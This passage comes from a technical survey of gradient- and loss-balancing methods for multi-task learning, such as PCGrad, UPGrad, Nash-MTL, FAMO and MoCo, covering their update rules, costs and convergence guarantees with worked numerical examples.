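For two objectives, PCGrad never produces a negative gain. With three or more, removing the conflict with one gradient can restore a conflict with another, and the outcome depends on the random order in which conflicts are removed. Liu and colleagues point out that PCGrad's steps do not solve a clear optimisation problem, which makes the method hard to analyse. They also think its reliance on a random order suggests that removing the conflicting part of a gradient may not always be right.

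If two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, both projections are zero and the update vanishes, even if the average loss could still fall. Yu and colleagues expect minibatch noise to make this rare.

UPGrad, the method of Quinton and Rey, avoids conflict even with three or more objectives. It replaces each gradient with the nearest vector that has a non-negative first-order gain for every objective, then averages the results. Any average of such vectors also has this property, so the update cannot harm any objective to first order.

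Projecting the plain average once, an idea based on an earlier method for continual learning, would also satisfy this condition. In the example, however, it gives the update (0, 1), with gains of 0 and 2, so objective 1 makes no progress. UPGrad instead projects each gradient separately, which gives (0.1, 1.2), with gains of 0.1 and 2.0, so both objectives improve. For two objectives, UPGrad's update is always half of PCGrad's.

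Finding the nearest point directly would mean searching a space with as many dimensions as the network has parameters. Quinton and Rey derive an equivalent problem with one weight per objective. For gradient i, the weights v solve

minimise over v: ‖v1 g1 + … + vm gm‖², subject to vᵢ ≥ 1 and vⱼ ≥ 0 for every other j

Each gradient thus keeps at least its own full weight and takes on whatever amounts of the others make the total shortest. For g1 the solution is v = (1, 0.2), which gives the same (0.2, 0.4) as before. (Chen and colleagues omit the constraints, and without them the solution would be v = 0.)

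Each gradient's contribution to UPGrad's update is proportional to its size, so a tiny gradient can't stall training as it can with MGDA. This also means that UPGrad, like PCGrad, favours objectives with large gradients. On CIFAR-10 with one objective per image, UPGrad reached 48.1%, slightly above averaging. Quinton and Rey have tested it only on this task and on synthetic functions, so they provide no direct evidence about multi-task networks.

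### Equal progress for every objective

IMTL-G and ConFIG both remove the influence of gradient length by making the update form the same angle with every gradient. Let uᵢ = gᵢ/‖gᵢ‖ be the gradient scaled to length one. IMTL-G, in the form that Chen and colleagues give, requires

u1·d = u2·d = … = um·d, with λ1 + … + λm = 1

These equations are linear in λ, so they have a closed-form solution if the gradients are linearly independent. In the example, the weights are about 0.82 and 0.18, and the update is (0.09, 0.37). The gains of 0.09 and 0.39 are proportional to the gradients' lengths.

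IMTL-G's equations allow negative weights, which can make the update harmful when there are three objectives. For example, no two of the gradients (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.1) conflict, but the solution has weights −0.75, −0.75 and 2.5, which give the update (−0.25, −0.25, 0.25). This update makes the same angle with all three gradients, but the angle exceeds 90 degrees, so a small step raises all three losses. Quinton and Rey accordingly list IMTL-G among the methods that can harm an objective.

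ConFIG comes from work on physics-informed networks, where the fit to an equation, its boundary conditions and its initial conditions each have their own loss. Hattler, Liu and Thuerey (2026), in *Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods*, give its rule in two steps. The first finds a direction v of length one:

v = p/‖p‖, where p is the shortest vector with uᵢ·p = 1 for every i

The second sets the length, d = (g1·v + … + gm·v) v. Requiring the inner products to equal 1 determines the sign, which IMTL-G does not. For the three gradients above, p is (1, 1, −1), exactly opposite to IMTL-G's update, and all three losses fall. In the two-gradient example, ConFIG gives (0.29, 1.22), with gains of 0.29 and 1.29.

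Requiring equal angles can make the update worse for every objective, even when the sign is right. With the same three gradients, and both updates scaled to length one, (1, 1, −1) has an inner product of 0.58 with each unit gradient, while (1, 1, 0) does better on all three, with 0.71, 0.71 and 0.94. Navon and colleagues made this criticism of IMTL-G, and it applies equally to ConFIG. The example also shows that ConFIG does not always have the largest possible angular margin, contrary to what Hattler and colleagues suggest.

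ConFIG's guarantee covers only the update it computes. In practice, this update goes to an optimiser such as Adam, which mixes it with past updates and rescales it for each parameter. The final step may therefore still harm an objective. Hattler and colleagues propose a correction. The same problem can affect the other methods described here.

### Treating the update as a bargain

Navon and colleagues borrow their rule from game theory. In a bargaining problem, several players must agree on one outcome, and a fixed default applies if they fail. Nash-MTL models each objective as a player whose utility is its gain gᵢ·d, with no update at all as the default. John Nash proved in the 1950s that only one solution satisfies four conditions:

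- No other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another.
- The order of the players does not matter.
- Removing outcomes that the players did not choose leaves the solution unchanged.
- Changing the units in which a player measures utility leaves the solution unchanged.

That solution maximises the sum of the logarithms of the gains:

maximise over d of bounded length: log(g1·d) + … + log(gm·d)

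At the maximum, the gradient of this expression must point along d. The gradient is the sum of the terms gᵢ/(gᵢ·d), so the weight of each objective in the update is the reciprocal of its gain. If G is the matrix whose columns are the gradients, then up to scaling

GᵀG λ = 1/λ

where 1/λ means taking the reciprocal of each entry. In the example the weights are about 3.08 and 0.69. The update is (0.32, 1.38), and the gains are 0.32 and 1.45.

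Navon and colleagues call the solution proportionally fair, meaning that switching to any other update of the same length would change the objectives' gains by percentages that sum to less than zero. For instance, switching to MGDA's update, scaled to the same length, would raise objective 1's gain by 62% but lower objective 2's by 64%.

For two objectives, Navon and colleagues note that Nash-MTL is equivalent to scaling both gradients to length one and adding them. Its update then points in the same direction as those of IMTL-G and ConFIG. The three directions can differ only with more than two objectives, where Nash-MTL does not require the update to make equal angles with all the gradients and so avoids the wasteful update described above.

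Navon and colleagues consider the condition about units the only one of the four that is unnatural for multi-task learning, but they defend it because it prevents one large gradient from dominating. Their results suggest that this condition accounts for much of Nash-MTL's benefit. When one network predicted 11 properties of molecules, Δm was 177.6 with equal weights and 62.0 with Nash-MTL. A simple baseline that minimises the sum of the logarithms of the losses is also unaffected by units but does not account for how the gradients interact. It reached 77.8, which is 86% of Nash-MTL's improvement over equal weights.

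Nash-MTL needs linearly independent gradients, and a solver must approximate λ because the equation has no general closed-form solution. Multiplying both sides of the equation by λ shows that the update always has length √m. Because the update does not shrink as training approaches a Pareto-stationary point, the step size must shrink instead.

FairGrad adds a parameter γ > 0 that controls how evenly the update distributes the gains. Chen and colleagues give its condition as

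GᵀG λ = λ^(−1/γ)

The left side is the vector of gains. Setting γ = 1 gives Nash-MTL. As γ grows, the right side approaches 1 for every objective and the gains become equal, as with MGDA. In the example, objective 2's gain is about 17.5 times objective 1's at γ = 0.5, 4.5 times at γ = 1 and 2.2 times at γ = 2.

This flexibility makes FairGrad sensitive to the units of each loss, which Nash-MTL is not. FairGrad's condition corresponds to maximising the sum of (gᵢ·d)^(1−γ)/(1−γ). Multiplying a loss by a constant k multiplies its term by k^(1−γ), which changes the direction unless γ is 1. Values of γ above 1 bring back some of MGDA's bias towards small gradients, and values below 1 favour large ones. The user also has to choose γ, and the right choice depends on how the losses are scaled.

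### Making the gradients well conditioned

Aligned-MTL treats conflict and unequal lengths as a single numerical problem, a large condition number of G. This number is the ratio of the largest to the smallest amount by which G stretches a unit vector. It is large if one gradient is much longer than the others or if two are nearly parallel or opposed, and it is 1 if the gradients are perpendicular and equally long. In the example it is about 10.4.

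The method replaces the gradients with the nearest equivalent that has a condition number of 1. Chen and colleagues express this through the matrix C = GᵀG of inner products. For task weights w and the smallest non-zero eigenvalue σ of C,

λ = √σ C^(−1/2) w

In the example, C^(−1/2) has rows (2.2, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.3). Multiplying G by this matrix turns the two gradients into the perpendicular unit vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Averaging them gives (−0.1, 0.7), and multiplying by √σ ≈ 0.44 gives about (−0.04, 0.31).

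This update gives equal gains for the two replacement gradients but a gain of −0.04 for the original objective 1. The replacement gradients no longer conflict with each other, but their average can still conflict with an original gradient. Quinton and Rey's classification shows that Aligned-MTL can harm an objective. The factor √σ also makes the update tiny when two gradients are almost identical, because σ is then close to zero. The objectives agree in this case, so a large step would help both.

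### Which objective does each method favour?

The methods return updates of very different lengths, but changing the step size can compensate for that, so their directions are more informative. An angle below 90 degrees means a positive gain.

| Method | Update | Gain of objective 1 | Gain of objective 2 | Angle to g1 | Angle to g2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (−1.50, 1.00) | −1.50 | 8.00 | 146° | 7° |
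| CAGrad, c = 0.4 | (−0.78, 1.00) | −0.78 | 5.12 | 128° | 26° |
| Aligned-MTL | (−0.04, 0.31) | −0.04 | 0.79 | 98° | 55° |
| PCGrad | (0.20, 2.40) | 0.20 | 4.00 | 85° | 68° |
| UPGrad | (0.10, 1.20) | 0.10 | 2.00 | 85° | 68° |
| Nash-MTL | (0.32, 1.38) | 0.32 | 1.45 | 77° | 77° |
| ConFIG | (0.29, 1.22) | 0.29 | 1.29 | 77° | 77° |
| IMTL-G | (0.09, 0.37) | 0.09 | 0.39 | 77° | 77° |
| FairGrad, γ = 2 | (0.52, 1.60) | 0.52 | 1.12 | 72° | 81° |
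| MGDA | (0.14, 0.34) | 0.14 | 0.14 | 68° | 85° |

For any two conflicting gradients g1 and g2, the MGDA and PCGrad updates point in directions that are mirror images about the line bisecting the angle between g1 and g2. PCGrad leans towards the larger gradient by the same angle as MGDA leans towards the smaller one, and the Nash-MTL update lies on the bisector.

Each of these update directions reflects a choice about how to balance the objectives, and the gradients alone cannot determine which choice is right. MGDA equalises the reductions in loss, which is sensible if the losses share a unit that matters to the user. With two objectives, Nash-MTL equalises the angles between the update and each gradient. This is safer if the units are arbitrary, but it gives an objective with a nearly flat loss as much influence as one with a steep loss.

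### Why users can't choose where training ends

All these rules use only the gradients at the current point. They can find steps that improve every objective, but the front contains many points where no such step exists, and most of the methods stop at the first one they reach.

For the losses f1 = θ² and f2 = (θ − 2)² from earlier, the starting point alone determines where on the Pareto front MGDA ends. At θ = 3 the gradients are 6 and 2, and MGDA follows the smaller one, which belongs to f2, until it reaches θ = 2, the best point for f2 and the worst on the front for f1. From θ = −1 it follows the gradient of f1 instead and ends at θ = 0. Liu and colleagues observed the same dependence in a two-parameter problem, where MGDA and PCGrad converged to different points on the front from different starting points.

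Some methods accept a preference vector, but it does not give the user control over the end point. Quinton and Rey note that UPGrad can use a weighted average of its projected gradients. *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (2023) multiplies each logarithm in the bargaining problem by a preference weight. These weights affect the route to the front but cannot move the solution along it. At θ = 1.9, the gradients are 3.8 and −0.2, so no step improves both losses. UPGrad's update is therefore zero for any weights, and even a user who puts 99% of the weight on f1 is left with f1 = 3.61. The bargaining problem has no solution there, because it requires an update that gives both objectives a positive gain. Aligned-MTL also accepts task weights, but whatever their values, the factor √σ makes its update shrink near every Pareto-stationary point where the gradients are otherwise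 independent.

CAGrad is a partial exception because, with c below 1, it heads for a stationary point of the average loss. This is a particular compromise, though not one the user has chosen. Liu and colleagues note that another main objective can replace the average. If that objective is a weighted sum, the user has the same control as with an ordinary weighted sum, but still can't reach non-convex parts of the Pareto front.

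## What do these methods cost, and what are the cheaper alternatives?

When all the losses are computed on the same minibatch, training on their weighted sum takes one backward pass per step, however many losses there are. Gradient balancing needs a separate gradient for each objective, so with m objectives and d shared parameters it takes m backward passes per step and stores m × d numbers. Many methods then solve a small optimisation problem to find the weights.

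For a network with one billion shared parameters, a gradient in 16-bit numbers takes up 2 GB. Storing a separate gradient for each of three objectives therefore takes 6 GB, compared with 2 GB for the single gradient of a weighted sum. Total memory grows by less than a factor of three, because the parameters and the optimiser state take up the same space either way.

MGDA and Nash-MTL compute their weights from the gradients' inner products alone, so a program does not need to hold all the gradients in memory at once. With three objectives, it could keep two gradients and recompute discarded ones when needed. This lowers storage to 4 GB but takes five backward passes instead of three.

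*CORE-MTL* (2026) reports running times on CelebA, a set of over 200,000 photographs of faces with 40 yes-or-no attributes, each treated as a task. With 10 tasks, one pass through the data took 86 seconds with equal weights and 690 seconds with PCGrad, which was also slightly less accurate. With 40 tasks, equal weights still took about 90 seconds, while PCGrad took 2,806. PCGrad's time grew fourfold, in line with the number of tasks, while the number of task pairs grew 17-fold, so the backward passes must account for most of the time rather than the comparisons between gradients.

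The solver can also be slow. In *FAMO*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023) ran several methods on a problem with only two parameters, where computing gradients takes almost no time. Nash-MTL took 25 times as long as their own method, which has no solver.

If every task has its own data, as is common with language tasks, a weighted sum also needs a backward pass for each task's minibatch. However, it can add each gradient to a running total, so it still stores only one. Compared with a weighted sum, gradient balancing then mainly needs more memory, not more time.

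### Four shortcuts

The table shows the approximate cost of each shortcut for ten objectives that share the same minibatch.

| Method | Backward passes through the shared layers, per step | Shared-parameter gradients in memory |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient balancing | 10 | 10 |
| Gradients at the last shared layer | 1 | 1 |
| Sampling four objectives | 4 | 4 |
| New weights every 50 steps | 1.18 on average | 10 at a refresh, otherwise 1 |
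| FAMO | 1 | 1 |

In a typical multi-task network, the last shared layer outputs a list of numbers, called features, and a small separate module for each task turns them into that task's output. Sener and Koltun's method computes each loss's gradient with respect to these features and uses those gradients, which are much smaller than the gradients for the shared parameters, to choose the loss weights. It then sends one weighted combination back through the shared layers. Chen and colleagues note that IMTL-G and Aligned-MTL also use this shortcut.

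The shortcut can miss conflicts in the shared parameters. Suppose the features are (θ1, 10θ2), and the two losses have feature gradients (1, 0.2) and (2, −0.4). These gradients have a positive inner product, and MGDA puts all its weight on the first because no weighted average of the two is shorter. But the gradients with respect to the parameters are (1, 2) and (2, −4), whose inner product is −6. A small descent step along the first gradient therefore raises the second loss, which MGDA on the full gradients would avoid.

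The CAGrad paper proposed sampling a random subset of the objectives at each step. The update doesn't account for objectives outside the sample and may make them worse.

Navon and colleagues instead compute new Nash-MTL weights only every few steps and train on a weighted sum in between, so the weights are out of date for most of training. On ten simulated robot tasks, they reported a success rate of 0.91 when they updated the weights every step, 0.85 every 50 steps and 0.87 every 100 steps. These drops are larger than the standard errors of 0.02 to 0.03. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment and got 0.80, 0.76 and 0.80, but their standard errors of at least 0.10 are too large to confirm the original drop.

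Frequent refreshes also help less than they seem to, because Adam averages gradients across steps and usually gives the newest one a weight of only a tenth. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Delve into the Applicability of Advanced Optimizers for Multi-Task Learning*, found that this averaging left FairGrad's update less aligned with both tasks' gradients on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes.

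### FAMO

FAMO (Fast Adaptive Multitask Optimization) infers what it needs from changes in the losses. Its aim is to make the smallest relative improvement as large as possible, where a loss that falls from 2 to 1.8 has improved by 10%. For small steps, this is MGDA applied to the logarithms of the losses, so the ideal weights z minimise

½‖z1 ∇log f1 + … + zm ∇log fm‖²

where ∇log fᵢ is the gradient of log fᵢ. Call the vector inside the norm d. The derivative of the whole expression with respect to zᵢ is ∇log fᵢ·d, which is the gain in log fᵢ from the update d. After a small step, this gain is approximately the drop in log fᵢ divided by the step size, so two loss values can replace a separate gradient.

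FAMO therefore updates the network using the current loss weights, compares each loss before and after, and moves some weight from the losses that fell quickly to those that fell slowly. Suppose both weights are 0.5, and a step reduces f1 from 2 to 1.8 and f2 from 1 to 0.99. The logarithms of the losses fall by 0.105 and 0.010. If the step size for the weights is 1, FAMO changes the weights z to (0.488, 0.512). Because the gradient of log f is the gradient of f divided by f, the original gradients get weights proportional to 0.488/1.8 and 0.512/0.99, or 34% and 66%.

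The weights lag behind the ideal ones, and the changes in loss also reflect the curvature of the loss surface. A decay parameter controls how quickly FAMO discounts earlier changes. Liu and colleagues found that results on Cityscapes depended heavily on this parameter, which they linked to one loss being near zero from the start. According to Chen and colleagues, the trick also works only for methods based on MGDA. MARIGOLD, from *Feed m Birds with One Scone* (2026), is meant to speed up gradient balancing in another way, by treating the balancing and the network's training as two nested optimisation problems.

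In its original tests, FAMO matched methods that need far more computation. Its Δm on CelebA was 1.21, compared with 2.84 for Nash-MTL. But *CRLoMTL* (Agiza, Shaffee and colleagues, 2026) tested seven methods on CelebA with a transformer network, and FAMO was the worst, with a Δm of 10.5. Dynamic weight average, a simpler method described below, scored −3.0, although it had been worse than FAMO in the original tests. The ranking of methods may therefore depend on the network or the training set-up.

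### Weights from the loss values

Loss balancing adjusts each objective's weight using loss values, which training computes anyway, so most of these methods take about as much compute as a weighted sum.

**Dynamic weight average** gives more weight to losses that are falling slowly. At step k, it computes the ratio of each loss's last two values and turns the ratios into weights that sum to m:

ωᵢ = fᵢ(k−1) / fᵢ(k−2)

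λᵢ = m exp(ωᵢ/γ) / (exp(ω1/γ) + … + exp(ωm/γ))

Suppose one loss has fallen from 1.0 to 0.8 and another from 0.50 to 0.49, so the ratios are 0.8 and 0.98. With γ = 2, the exponentials are exp(0.8/2) ≈ 1.492 and exp(0.98/2) ≈ 1.632. The weights are 2 × 1.492/3.124 ≈ 0.96 and 2 × 1.632/3.124 ≈ 1.04. The first loss fell by 20% and the second by only 2%, but both weights stay close to 1. A smaller γ moves the weights further apart, and γ = 0.1 would give 0.28 and 1.72.

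Dynamic weight average does not correct for units. Multiplying a loss by 10 leaves its ratio and its weight unchanged, so its gradient is still ten times as large. On QM9, the molecule dataset from the previous section, the losses differ by factors of more than 1,000. Dynamic weight average had a Δm of 175.3 there, hardly better than equal weights. The method also gives a neglected task about the same weight as one that has already converged, since both have ratios close to 1.

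**Uncertainty weighting** learns a number sᵢ for each task along with the network's parameters. It minimises

Σ (fᵢ / (2sᵢ²) + log sᵢ)

Here sᵢ stands for the noise in task i, so noisier tasks get less weight. The logarithm stops training from reducing the total simply by making every sᵢ huge. **IMTL-L**, the loss-balancing counterpart of IMTL-G, is similar and minimises

Σ (exp(sᵢ) fᵢ − sᵢ)

These two formulas have nearly the same effect. For a fixed loss, the best sᵢ is √fᵢ in uncertainty weighting and −log fᵢ in IMTL-L. Substituting these values gives ½ + ½ log fᵢ and 1 + log fᵢ, respectively. Both methods would therefore minimise the sum of the logarithms of the losses if they found the best sᵢ at every step.

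Lin, Jiang and colleagues proved this for IMTL-L in *Dual-Balancing for Multi-Task Learning* (2023), and they recommend taking the logarithm of the losses directly. IMTL-L updates sᵢ by a single gradient step per iteration, so its weights lag behind the losses. On the NYUv2 indoor images, Δm was 1.92 with IMTL-L and −0.06 with the logarithm.

Taking the logarithm of each loss removes the effect of units but doesn't guarantee a balanced result. For the two quadratics θ² and (θ − 2)², the sum of the logarithms falls without limit as θ approaches either 0 or 2. The balanced solution θ = 1 is a local maximum, so gradient descent from θ = 0.9 moves toward 0. In general, the weight 1/fᵢ grows as the loss fᵢ shrinks, so a task whose loss is already low can get more and more weight.

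This may have happened on QM9. *Scalable Bilevel Loss Balancing for Multi-Task Learning* (Xiao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) lists results in which the network trained on logarithms beat the single-task networks on four closely related energy properties. But its error on the energy of the highest occupied orbital was 149.8, about two and a half times the single-task error of 60.6.

**Random weighting** draws new weights from a fixed distribution at each step, which amounts to equal weighting plus noise. Chen and colleagues suggest that the noise helps training escape poor local minima. Random weighting is a useful control for methods designed to choose weights intelligently. On CelebA it reached a Δm of 1.46, better than Nash-MTL, CAGrad and PCGrad, but it did worse than equal weighting on QM9.

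### Choosing weights on validation data

MOML (Multi-Objective Meta Learning) chooses loss weights by their effect on held-out validation data. This is a bilevel problem, with one optimisation nested inside another. The inner one trains the network with the current loss weights, and the outer one adjusts those weights to lower the validation losses.

To improve the loss weights, MOML must compute how changing them would change the trained network. This requires second derivatives through all the inner training steps, so time and memory grow quickly with the number of inner steps and the size of the network. Auto-λ reduces the computation by summing the validation losses and estimating the required derivative with finite differences. FORUM rewrites the inner problem as a constraint and needs only first derivatives. Chen and colleagues still list all three as exceptions to the rule that loss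 balancing is computationally efficient.

Xiao and colleagues also use a bilevel method, but without validation data. Their outer problem is to make the normalised training losses as equal as possible, and a small network outputs the loss weights. They left out a computationally demanding inner loop after finding that the term it computes was typically over 100 times smaller than the term they kept. Their method took at most 1.11 times as long to train as a weighted sum. On CelebA, Nash-MTL took about 12 times as long as their method.

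The 1.11 figure covers a single run. The method's penalty constant came from a coarse search over six values and then a finer one, so the full compute includes several runs. The method also has two variants, and neither is always better. One had a Δm of 49.5 on QM9, against 113.6 for the other, but did worse on Cityscapes. The compute for such searches could also be used to tune fixed weights, and a later section makes that comparison.

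### Equalising the sizes of the gradients

GradNorm and DB-MTL deal with gradients of unequal length but do not remove conflicts in direction. **GradNorm** adjusts the weights by one gradient step at a time to reduce

Σ | ‖λᵢ gᵢ‖ − c rᵢ^γ |

Here c is the average length of the weighted gradients. The number rᵢ is the fraction of its initial value that loss i still has, divided by the average of this fraction over all tasks. Tasks that are behind have rᵢ above 1, so GradNorm aims to give them longer gradients. (Chen and colleagues omit the absolute value, without which the smallest weights would always be best.)

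The gradients (1, 0) and (−4, 2) from the previous section have lengths 1 and 4.47. If both tasks have made equal progress, GradNorm's target for each length is the average, 2.74. GradNorm adjusts the task weights gradually to move the lengths toward this target, but the gradients keep changing as it does so. Lin and colleagues therefore object that GradNorm can't guarantee equal lengths at any given step, and that it doesn't account for how long the combined update should be.

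**DB-MTL** (Dual-Balancing Multi-Task Learning) takes the logarithm of each loss, keeps a moving average of each gradient, scales these averages to the length of the longest, and adds them. If the two vectors above were these averages, the update would be about (0.47, 2.00), in the same direction as Nash-MTL's. With three or more objectives, the sum can harm one of them, for example when two gradients point in the opposite direction to the third.

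Lin and colleagues chose the longest gradient because one long gradient among short ones suggests that a task has not yet converged, so training should keep taking large steps. This choice beat the shortest, mean and median lengths in their tests. They also tested the method's two parts separately on QM9, where Δm was 146.3 with equal weights, 74.4 with only the logarithm, 65.7 with only the gradient scaling and 58.1 with both. The logarithm alone therefore gave most of the improvement, and it needs only one backward pass. DB-MTL needs m passes and stores m × d numbers for its moving averages throughout training.

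### Many objectives and very large models

Gradient balancing is still feasible with many objectives in some settings. In *Exploring the Potential of Multi-objective Optimization for Single-task Model Learning*, Khosrowshahli, Park and colleagues (2026) applied MGDA, UPGrad and Aligned-MTL to image classification with up to 100 objectives, one for each class. Gradient balancing becomes difficult when there are many objectives and the network is also large.

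*Decentralized Instruction Tuning* (2026) calculates the memory and time these methods would need to train a model with 3 billion parameters on 136 tasks. The gradients alone would take up about 816 GB, more than the 640 GB of memory on a machine with eight A100 processors, and PCGrad would need an estimated 17 days or more for each pass through the data. According to the paper, no one is known to have used PCGrad or GradNorm on more than 100 tasks with a model of at least a billion parameters.

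In distributed training, several machines each process part of a minibatch and then average their gradients. A weighted sum requires them to exchange one gradient per step, while exact gradient balancing requires m. Loss balancing and FAMO require one gradient plus the m loss values. *Decentralized Instruction Tuning* splits the tasks according to their conflicts, trains separate models, and merges their weights, so the machines don't have to coordinate at every step.

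For very large models, explicit weights remain the simplest option. *WePM* (2026) trains a multimodal language model with a fixed weight and a fixed sampling rate for each task. It processes one batch at a time and adds each gradient to a running total, so it only has to store one batch's intermediate results. The method leaves the directions of the task gradients unchanged and is meant only to keep differences in loss scale or dataset size from determining which task dominates.

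Fine-tuning with adapters makes gradient balancing more practical. An adapter is a small set of new parameters added to a network whose original parameters stay fixed. With 10 million adapter parameters and three objectives, the 16-bit gradients take only 60 MB. However, each objective still needs its own backward pass through the large network to reach the adapters. Agiza and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each of four vision tasks and merged them during training. Their method used 14.35 GB of memory, within 6% of the alternative that used the least, but the separate task passes took 46% of each step's time.

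## What do these methods guarantee, and why does training become unstable?

Theorems about gradient balancing usually show that training approaches a Pareto-stationary point, where some weighted average of the gradients is zero. For non-convex losses, such a point can be much worse on every objective than other attainable points.

### Stationary but far from optimal

A Pareto-stationary point can be much worse than another point on every loss. One example uses the losses f1 = 3θ⁴ − 16θ³ + 18θ² + 27 and f2 = (θ − 4)². The loss f1 has a local minimum at θ = 0, a local maximum at θ = 1 and its global minimum at θ = 3. The point θ = 0 is Pareto-stationary because the gradient of f1 is zero there, but the losses (f1, f2) are (27, 16) at θ = 0 and (0, 1) at θ = 3.

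MGDA with small steps, starting from θ = −1, moves right and stops at θ = 0. Between 0 and 1 the two gradients have opposite signs, so all these points are Pareto-stationary too. Getting to θ = 3 means crossing the hump in f1, which a method that never raises a loss can't do. Gradient descent on a weighted sum can cross it if the weights are suitable. With weights of 0.4 on f1 and 0.6 on f2, the weighted gradient of f2 outweighs that of f1 all the way over the hump, and training ends at θ ≈ 3.04 with losses of about (0.05, 0.92). With equal weights, training gets stuck at θ ≈ 0.36.

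*Three-Way Trade-Off in Multi-Objective Learning* (Chen, Fernando and colleagues, 2023) restates the result that a Pareto-stationary point is weakly Pareto-optimal if the losses are convex, and Pareto-optimal if they are strongly convex.

Even then, the guarantee does not require any balance between the objectives. Oliveira and Takahashi (2021) observe in *An incremental descent method for multi-objective optimization* that the most efficient known way to reach a Pareto-stationary point was to ignore all but one objective. Any minimum of that one loss is Pareto-stationary.

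### How fast MGDA gets there

With full gradients, computed on the whole dataset, MGDA's speed follows from the fact that its update d gives every objective a gain of at least ‖d‖². Suppose no gradient changes by more than L times the distance moved. A step of size 1/L then lowers every loss by at least ‖d‖²/(2L). No loss can fall by more than Δ, the gap between its starting value and its lowest possible value, so after K steps the shortest update so far satisfies

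‖d‖ ≤ √(2LΔ/K)

Halving this bound takes four times as many steps, as it does for gradient descent on a single loss. *Global o(1/k^2) Merit Complexity of Regularized Newton Methods for Convex Multiobjective Optimization* (2026) credits this K^(−1/2) rate to Fliege, Vaz and Vicente, who also proved a 1/K rate for convex losses and a geometric rate for strongly convex losses. According to the survey by Chen and colleagues, the convergence proofs for CAGrad, Nash-MTL and PCGrad take a similar approach. Quinton and Rey prove that UPGrad converges to the Pareto front, but only for convex losses. Without convexity, they show that the updates shrink.

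Using the separate gradients doesn't make convergence faster in the worst case. *Complexity Bounds for Smooth Multiobjective Optimization* (2025) notes that accelerated gradient descent on a fixed weighted sum of convex losses comes within order 1/T of Pareto stationarity after T steps. It proves that no deterministic gradient-based method can improve on that order for every problem.

### How minibatch noise biases the update

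A minibatch gradient is noisy but unbiased, meaning it equals the full gradient on average. A weighted sum of these gradients is also unbiased if the weights are fixed, but MGDA's weighted sum is biased because its weights depend on the same noisy gradients it combines.

If two objectives have true gradients of 1 and 3 for a single parameter, MGDA puts all its weight on the smaller gradient, so its update is 1. Now suppose noise makes the first gradient 4 or −2 with equal chance, which still averages 1, while the second stays at 3.

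| First gradient | Weight on objective 1 | MGDA's update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no noise) | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 |
| −2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Average of the two noisy cases | 0.3 | 1.5 |

The average update is 50% too large, and the first objective's average weight falls from 1 to 0.3. Taking more steps doesn't remove the error, because every step has the same bias. An earlier analysis of the same method missed this bias, which Liu and Vicente identified in *The stochastic multi-gradient algorithm for multi-objective optimization* (2019).

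With more parameters, noise can also turn the update in the wrong direction. In *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning*, Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2022) added noise to the gradients of a two-parameter problem. MGDA with exact gradients reached the Pareto front from every starting point. With noisy gradients, PCGrad, CAGrad and MGDA ended at dominated points from some starting points.

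### Five remedies

The survey by Chen and colleagues compares the theoretical guarantees of the main remedies. In these guarantees, ε is the permitted distance from Pareto stationarity, usually measured by the squared length of MGDA's full-gradient update. All the results assume smooth losses.

| Method | Remedy | Further assumptions | Samples needed, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMG | Growing batches | Convex losses, bounded gradients | ε⁻⁴ |
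| CR-MOGM | Smoothed weights | Bounded losses and gradients | ε⁻² |
| MoCo | Tracked gradients | Bounded losses and gradients | ε⁻² |
| MoDo | Two independent minibatches | Bounded gradients | ε⁻² |
| SDMGrad | Two minibatches and a target direction | Bounded gradients | ε⁻² |

The ε⁻² results match the rate for stochastic gradient descent on a single loss.

SMG, Liu and Vicente's method, reduces the noise itself. In the example, averaging 100 independent samples of the first gradient would cut its standard deviation from 3 to 0.3. The average would then nearly always lie between 0 and 3, so MGDA would give it all the weight and the mean update would be close to 1. But SMG's batches grow in proportion to the number of steps taken, so if the first batch has one sample, 10,000 steps use about 50 million samples.

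CR-MOGM keeps the batch size fixed and smooths the weights. If λ̂ is the weight vector that MGDA computes from the current minibatch, CR-MOGM uses

λ(k) = (1 − γ) λ̂(k) + γ λ(k−1)

With γ close to 1, the weights hardly depend on the current noise, but they are still biased. In the example they would settle near 0.3 and 0.7, and the average update would be 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3 = 2.4, even further from the correct value of 1. CR-MOGM can still converge, because over any short stretch it is close to ordinary stochastic gradient descent on a fixed weighted sum. PSMGD, which recomputes the weights only every few steps, has a guarantee of the same order, which gives this shortcut some theoretical support.

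MoCo, from Fernando and colleagues, tracks each objective's gradient with a moving average yᵢ:

yᵢ ← yᵢ − β (yᵢ − gᵢ)

It computes both the weights and the update from these averages. In the example, y1 would approach the true value of 1, and MGDA would again give it nearly all the weight. This requires storing an extra vector for each objective. The ε⁻² guarantee also depends on the losses staying bounded during training. Without this assumption, the original bound was ε⁻¹², so a tenfold reduction in ε would take a trillion times as many samples. (An intermediate bound of ε⁻²·⁵ allows for more bias in the individual gradient estimates.) Chen, Fernando and colleagues later improved the ε⁻¹² bound to ε⁻⁸. According to the survey, MoCo's analysis also requires on the order of m¹⁰ steps for m objectives, or ten billion steps for ten objectives, ignoring constant factors.

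MoCo's benefit is hard to isolate. On the Cityscapes street scenes, its Δm was 9.90, compared with 11.64 for CAGrad and 44.14 for MGDA. But Zhou and colleagues list MGDA's Cityscapes score as 44.14 in one table and 7.29 in another, so the training set-up may matter more than MoCo's correction. On ten simulated robot tasks, adding MoCo's tracking to CAGrad raised the success rate from 0.83 to 0.86, which is within the standard errors.

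MoDo, from Chen, Fernando and colleagues, moves the weights by a small step at each iteration instead of solving for them. The slope of ½‖Gλ‖² with respect to the weights λ is GᵀGλ, where the columns of G are the gradients. Because this multiplies gradients together, using the same minibatch for both factors gives the wrong average. In the example, the first gradient is truly 1, so its square is 1, but the average of 4² and (−2)² is 10. Starting from equal weights, the true slope is (2, 6), so a step shifts weight towards objective 1. With a single minibatch the average slope is (6.5, 6), so the step shifts weight away from objective 1 on average. MoDo computes the two factors from independent minibatches, so the average of their product equals the product of their averages, and the average slope is again (2, 6).

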